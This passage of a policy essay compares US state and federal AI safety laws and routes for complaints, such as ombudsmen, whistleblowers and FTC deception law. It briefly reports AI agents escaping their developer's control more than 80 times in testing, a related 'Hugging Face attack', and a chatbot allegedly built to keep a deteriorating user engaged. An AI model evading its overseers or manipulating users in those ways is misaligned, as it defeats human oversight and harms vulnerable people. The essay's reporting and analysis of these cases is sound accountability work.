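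The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or, in effect, regulations. These were reasonable complaints, although a commission can make up for gaps in its members' expertise if it can hire staff. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 37 to 0.

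Legislators had meant SB 813 to work alongside AB 1405, a bill to create a public registry of AI auditors. The registry would list who does audits, while designation as an IVO means the state considers an auditor an expert. In July, AB 1405 was still in the Senate's appropriations committee, and SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed. The signed law has no such condition, so California can designate IVOs without the registry.

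Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405 in a letter, complaining that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for its methods and conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may do them. SB 813 should supply many of those rules by 2028, and the industry would then need a different argument against compulsory audits.

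### Illinois and New York

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 without waiting for such rules. The bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does. From 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

According to the committee's analysis, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer publishes a high-level summary, while the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency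 can see the report itself.

This is a much stronger check than anything in SB 53. If a team skipped a promised biological test to meet a launch date, the auditor would have a right to the records that showed it. But the auditor mainly assesses whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer could pass if its framework promised an easy test and the team ran it on time.

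Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards exist for dangerous AI capabilities, so auditors will have a lot of discretion. California will have criteria for good auditors but won't require developers to hire them. A developer could solve both problems by hiring an IVO designated by California for its Illinois audit. But California doesn't have to publish its criteria until the start of 2028, so the first Illinois audits may begin before the agency has designated anyone.

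New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, still far below the gain in the earlier example.

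The New York office could matter more than the larger fines. An attorney general also handles matters such as consumer fraud and pollution, but officials who read AI frameworks all year may notice when a company quietly weakens its biological threshold. They still could not reject the threshold in advance.

### The FRONTIER Act

No comparable federal law was in force by December. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

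*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, comply with it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The bill defines "large" differently from state laws. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a developer would qualify if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up that had trained such a model, with $200 million of revenue and $3 billion of spending, would fall outside the main duties of SB 53 but come under the federal law.

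Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending would face a tougher check. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that licensed IVOs would judge whether these developers' frameworks were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. These IVOs would have a much broader role than California's, despite the shared name. For example, a developer that faithfully ran an easy biological test could pass an Illinois audit but fail this one.

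The FRONTIER Act is therefore the closest American proposal to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that a government-licensed private organisation would judge the companies' rules. King likes this because Congress wouldn't have to write technical details into a statute that would soon be out of date.

IVOs could disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One might tolerate a 10-point rise in novices' success with a biological task, while another might tolerate only 3. Developers who could choose their IVO would prefer the more tolerant one. Under the sponsors' broader discussion draft in June, developers would have hired the IVOs, but a federal centre would have licensed them, reviewed their results and disciplined those that failed to meet the law's requirements. A strict licensing body could narrow the differences between IVOs, though it would need the same scarce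 experts.

According to BillTrack50, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California has no equivalent power under SB 53 or SB 813.

CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind, but it endorsed only parts of the bill.

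### The fight over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. Companies dislike satisfying several sets of rules. The trade group CCIA opposed a Connecticut bill and warned the state's governor about a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The cost of a second audit is a minor objection for companies that make billions of dollars a year, though contradictory rules would be a more serious one.

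The bill changed after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

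Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, an approach known as "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's existing law might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but require no audits, so a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

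The new Congress meets in January and will have to start again on any unfinished bill. The Democratic majorities should help Trahan, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

### Anthropic's draft bill

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft federal law. The draft would require developers to test their most advanced models, disclose the findings and undergo periodic evaluation by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. As in California, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome.

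An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other part of the government from stopping the model's development or use.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses them to decide which dangers a framework must address, not when the government may intervene.

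That standard is hard to meet when tests are inconclusive. Suppose an evaluator reports that it can't rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The Commerce Department might be unable to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the developer could launch the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had favoured regulating AI like aviation, where a manufacturer has to show that its plane is safe before anyone flies in it. Under the reported draft, the government would instead have to show that the model was dangerous.

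Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. The government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and the Pentagon had banned it in February. An official who can suspend a model by emergency order could misuse that power against a company the president dislikes. Involving a judge would make such misuse harder but would take longer, which matters if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. Congress could reduce both risks by allowing an emergency order that expires within days unless a judge extends it.

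The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so its position on the override depends on whether it considers this draft strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support his view that it is weaker, since they don't assign anyone to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate.

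### The American arrangements compared

Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly give an outsider the job of judging whether a developer's own framework is adequate.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who approves it | Who checks conduct | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The signatories, with each company designing its own controls | The signatories | The company, its board and an auditor it hires | Criticism and lost trust |
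| SB 53, California | The developer, on subjects the law lists | Nobody outside the company | The attorney general, without a compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 813, California | A state agency, for auditors only | The agency designates auditors, not frameworks | An IVO, if a developer hires one | An auditor can lose its designation |
| SB 315, Illinois | The developer, on subjects the law lists | Nobody outside the company | An outside auditor every year from 2028 | The auditor reports it, and the attorney general can read the report |
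| RAISE Act, New York | The developer, on subjects the law lists | Nobody outside the company | A state office from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | A licensed IVO, for the largest developers | An independent auditor every year | Emergency orders if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | Congress, for the duties to test and disclose | Nobody, in the reported terms | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge can suspend a model if the risk is severe and imminent |

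## Who can complain about a broken commitment, and what can they obtain?

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a biological test before every release, then launches a new model without running it. This would violate California's SB 53, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. An employee, a customer, a victim or a campaign group can report the missing test to him, but he doesn't have to respond.

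A working complaints system needs someone entitled to complain and a body that has to respond. That body needs the power to obtain evidence, because the complainant will rarely have the test records. It must be able to order a remedy, such as a correction, compensation or a halt to a launch. It should also publish its decisions so everyone can see how it interprets commitments.

### British newspapers and their regulators

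From 1991 the Press Complaints Commission handled complaints about British newspapers. The newspapers paid for it, and serving editors sat on it. It could require a paper to publish a critical ruling, but it couldn't impose fines or compel anyone to give evidence.

These weaknesses mattered most when the News of the World hacked people's voicemail. A reporter and a private investigator went to prison in 2007, and the paper blamed them alone. In 2009, The Guardian reported that the hacking had been much more widespread. The commission investigated and reported that it had seen no new evidence that anyone else was involved. It withdrew its report in July 2011, when the scale of the hacking became clear and the paper closed. Most of the victims could not have complained earlier, because they didn't know anyone had listened to their messages. People outside an AI company also can't complain about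 a skipped test if the company keeps it secret.

The government asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate. His 2012 report concluded that the commission had handled complaints but was not really a regulator. He wanted the industry to set up an independent body that could investigate newspapers and fine them up to 1% of turnover, with a maximum of £1 million. Another body would check that regulator against published criteria, much as accreditation bodies check auditors. A royal charter created the second body, the Press Recognition Panel, which recognised a regulator called Impress in 2016.

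Impress's members are mostly small local and online publishers. Most national newspapers had already joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and has not sought recognition. The Guardian and the Financial Times joined neither. Many newspapers objected that official recognition would give politicians influence over the press. The objection is serious for newspapers, which must be free to criticise the government, but much weaker for companies that test AI models.

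IPSO can also impose fines of up to £1 million, but only after a formal investigation into serious and systemic failings, and it fined nobody in its first decade. In December 2022 more than 25,000 people complained about Jeremy Clarkson's column in The Sun about the Duchess of Sussex. IPSO took up complaints from two women's charities, because its rules let representative groups complain about significant breaches. It upheld the complaint of discrimination, rejected those of inaccuracy and harassment, and made The Sun publish a summary of the ruling. Nobody received any money, but the charities got a reasoned public decision in about six months.

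Parliament had tried to give publishers a reason to join a recognised regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher that didn't join could have been made to pay both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. If each side had spent £200,000, the winning newspaper could have paid £400,000 in total instead of recovering most of its own costs. Newspapers objected, with some justification, that this would punish accurate reporting. Ministers never brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

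Without section 40, a large publisher had little to gain from joining Impress. Unlike Australia's online safety regulator, the Press Recognition Panel could not bind publishers that stayed out. A recognised complaints body for AI would have the same difficulty if developers lost nothing by staying out.

### Decisions that bind the firm

British financial firms can't opt out of the Financial Ombudsman Service. A customer complains to the firm first, and the firm usually has eight weeks to give its final answer. The customer can then go to the ombudsman, who decides what would be fair and reasonable and can demand documents from the firm. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm and a court can enforce it. A customer who rejects it can still sue.

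The service is free for customers, can award more than £400,000 and publishes its final decisions. It received more than 300,000 new complaints in 2024–25. Its ombudsmen must consider relevant industry codes, so a voluntary promise can influence a binding decision.

A similar service for AI could help a small company that bought a model because of its developer's safety promises. The ombudsman could read the test records, find that the developer had skipped the biological test and order a refund. But the scheme is designed for customers with individual losses. Someone who lives near a person trying to make a biological weapon would have no loss to claim for until the weapon had harmed them.

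### Responding to the skipped test

No AI ombudsman of this kind exists, so people have to use a mixture of regulators and courts.

| Complainant | In the European Union | In California | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Report to the AI Office | Report to the attorney general | An investigation, and a legal claim if the employer retaliates |
| Business customer | Complain to the AI Office, if it builds its own AI system on the model | Sue over its contract or a misleading claim | An investigation, a refund or damages |
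| Injured person | Sue under product liability law | Sue for negligence or over a defective product | Compensation |
| Campaign group | Sue on consumers' behalf, if it is an approved consumer body | Write to the attorney general, or sue if it has lost money or property | A court order, and sometimes refunds for consumers |

The employee is the only one of the four likely to know about the skipped test before Monday. SB 53 protects some employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety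 incidents. A marketing employee who noticed the missing test would not qualify, nor would a freelance tester.

Other laws partly fill this gap when a company breaks a promise. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. The marketing employee could rely on it, though the freelancer probably couldn't. European whistleblower law, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors and former staff.

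Before these laws, employees who spoke out could face a large personal risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

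An employee's legal protection also depends on whom they tell. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Nobody has published what they shared, so it is unclear whether any law protected them. But SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the skipped test would have a much weaker legal claim to protection than one who told the attorney general.

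A business customer's best protection is its contract. If the contract required the developer to follow its safety framework, the customer might be able to cancel and claim damages, although the developer's terms may limit the amount. In Europe, a company that builds its own AI system on the model can send the AI Office a reasoned complaint that the developer has broken the AI Act. The AI Office can then investigate, but the complainant gets no compensation.

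An injured person can claim compensation but may find it hard to prove what caused the injury. Suppose a novice used the untested model to make a biological weapon. The victim might have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have added safeguards, and that those safeguards would have stopped the attacker. If each of these were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be 34%, while American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not.

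Lawsuits can be more direct when they come from users or from other people hurt after someone used a chatbot. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of designing its GPT-4o model to keep a man talking while his mental health deteriorated. More than 30 lawsuits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Breaking a promise in a voluntary code would not by itself trigger that presumption.

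California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but a private plaintiff can sue only if it lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, makes claims under this law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a court order, since the law doesn't let private plaintiffs win damages.

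### When a published promise becomes a deceptive claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and would matter to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for biological risks before release, the claim becomes false when it releases one without that test. Nobody could disprove a vaguer claim, such as that safety is at the heart of its work. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a complaint by Hewlett-Packard shareholders that the company's code of ethics had misled them. The chief executive had broken the code, but the court said that such codes express aspirations.

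A regulator may also have to show that customers cared about the promise. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may never have thought about biological tests, but a hospital or government department is more likely to have chosen the developer partly for its safety record.

The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives people in this way. Facebook settled a case about broken privacy promises in 2011 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement order. Deception law can also apply to certifiers. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, paid $200,000 in 2014 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped annual re-checks more than 1,000 times.

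The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) cites a source who said the agency would examine possible unfair or deceptive practices, and probably harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The agency planned to demand information and question senior executives. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation, but that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

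A company that can be penalized for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report while it fought the case, which it settled for $1.5 million in 2003. The effect was temporary, as Nike started publishing again in 2005 and included a list of its suppliers' factories. Kasky was able to sue without having lost any money, but since 2004 California law has required private plaintiffs in such cases to show a loss.

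An AI developer covered by SB 53 must publish something, but its promises can be vague. To get precise promises, a regulator would have to require them, for instance by making every developer state which test it will run and what result would delay a launch.

### Complaints against OpenAI in 2026

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation about five weeks after the law took effect, in a case that depended on one ambiguous sentence. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

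OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model. It believed the model lacked this autonomy but said it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

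OpenAI may have read its own sentence correctly, but an ombudsman would have had to choose an interpretation and publish the reasons. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The Midas Project's later allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control and biological and similar weapons. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said does not assess loss of control.

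OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It described the older framework as the foundation of its safety work, and the newer one as explaining how that work meets particular legal requirements. In this answer, OpenAI didn't explain where the promised tiers are. If the attorney general proved three violations and won the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would pay $3 million. Nobody had reported an official finding on either allegation by early December.

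On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it was testing its models under strict control but failed to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims are brought under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still become relevant.

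The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 episodes once, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants. But courts can count violations differently. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under California's consumer laws because a court counted every misleading document about its pelvic implants as a separate violation.

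In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Other developers' incidents support part of his answer, but they don't show whether OpenAI's own assurances were true.

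The attorney general's complaint also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence, even with a subpoena. It says OpenAI responded to the state's demands mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A regulator with legal powers can still depend on insiders to tell it which documents to demand. Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

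Campaigners have had less success getting an official to reconsider a deal. In 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring if it met certain conditions. In EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to reconsider the agreement, but it had no power to compel him. One condition, that OpenAI appoint an extra non-profit director by a set deadline, was precise enough for critics to check. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which attacks the company's record, accepts that OpenAI did this about six weeks early.

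### Can a complaint arrive in time?

Complaints work best when many people suffer similar, limited losses. An ombudsman can get a customer a refund and learn from the pattern of cases. But a biological attack could kill its victims before anyone complained, and no refund would repair the harm. The money for compensation might also run out. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

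Insiders can report a problem before anyone is hurt. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. Inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate the following year. Her complaint succeeded because the agency could inspect the laboratory and shut it down. But she wrote more than a year after leaving the company, and by then patients had already received unreliable results.

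An employee who discovered on Thursday that the biological test was missing would have four days before the Monday launch. The attorney general took almost four months to sue after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. He could ask for an emergency court order much faster, but he would need a simple case. Proving that a model is dangerous would take experts and probably weeks of testing, while two documents might be enough to prove that the developer promised a test and has no record of running it. A precise promise therefore gives the employee a much better chance of stopping the launch.

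The employee also has to be willing to speak. Some of Boeing's in-house checkers knew about the alarming 737 MAX simulator test, but the FAA didn't receive the result. A dismissed employee with legal protection may win compensation years later, but that won't necessarily save their career in an industry with few employers. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the whistleblower reports received under SB 53.
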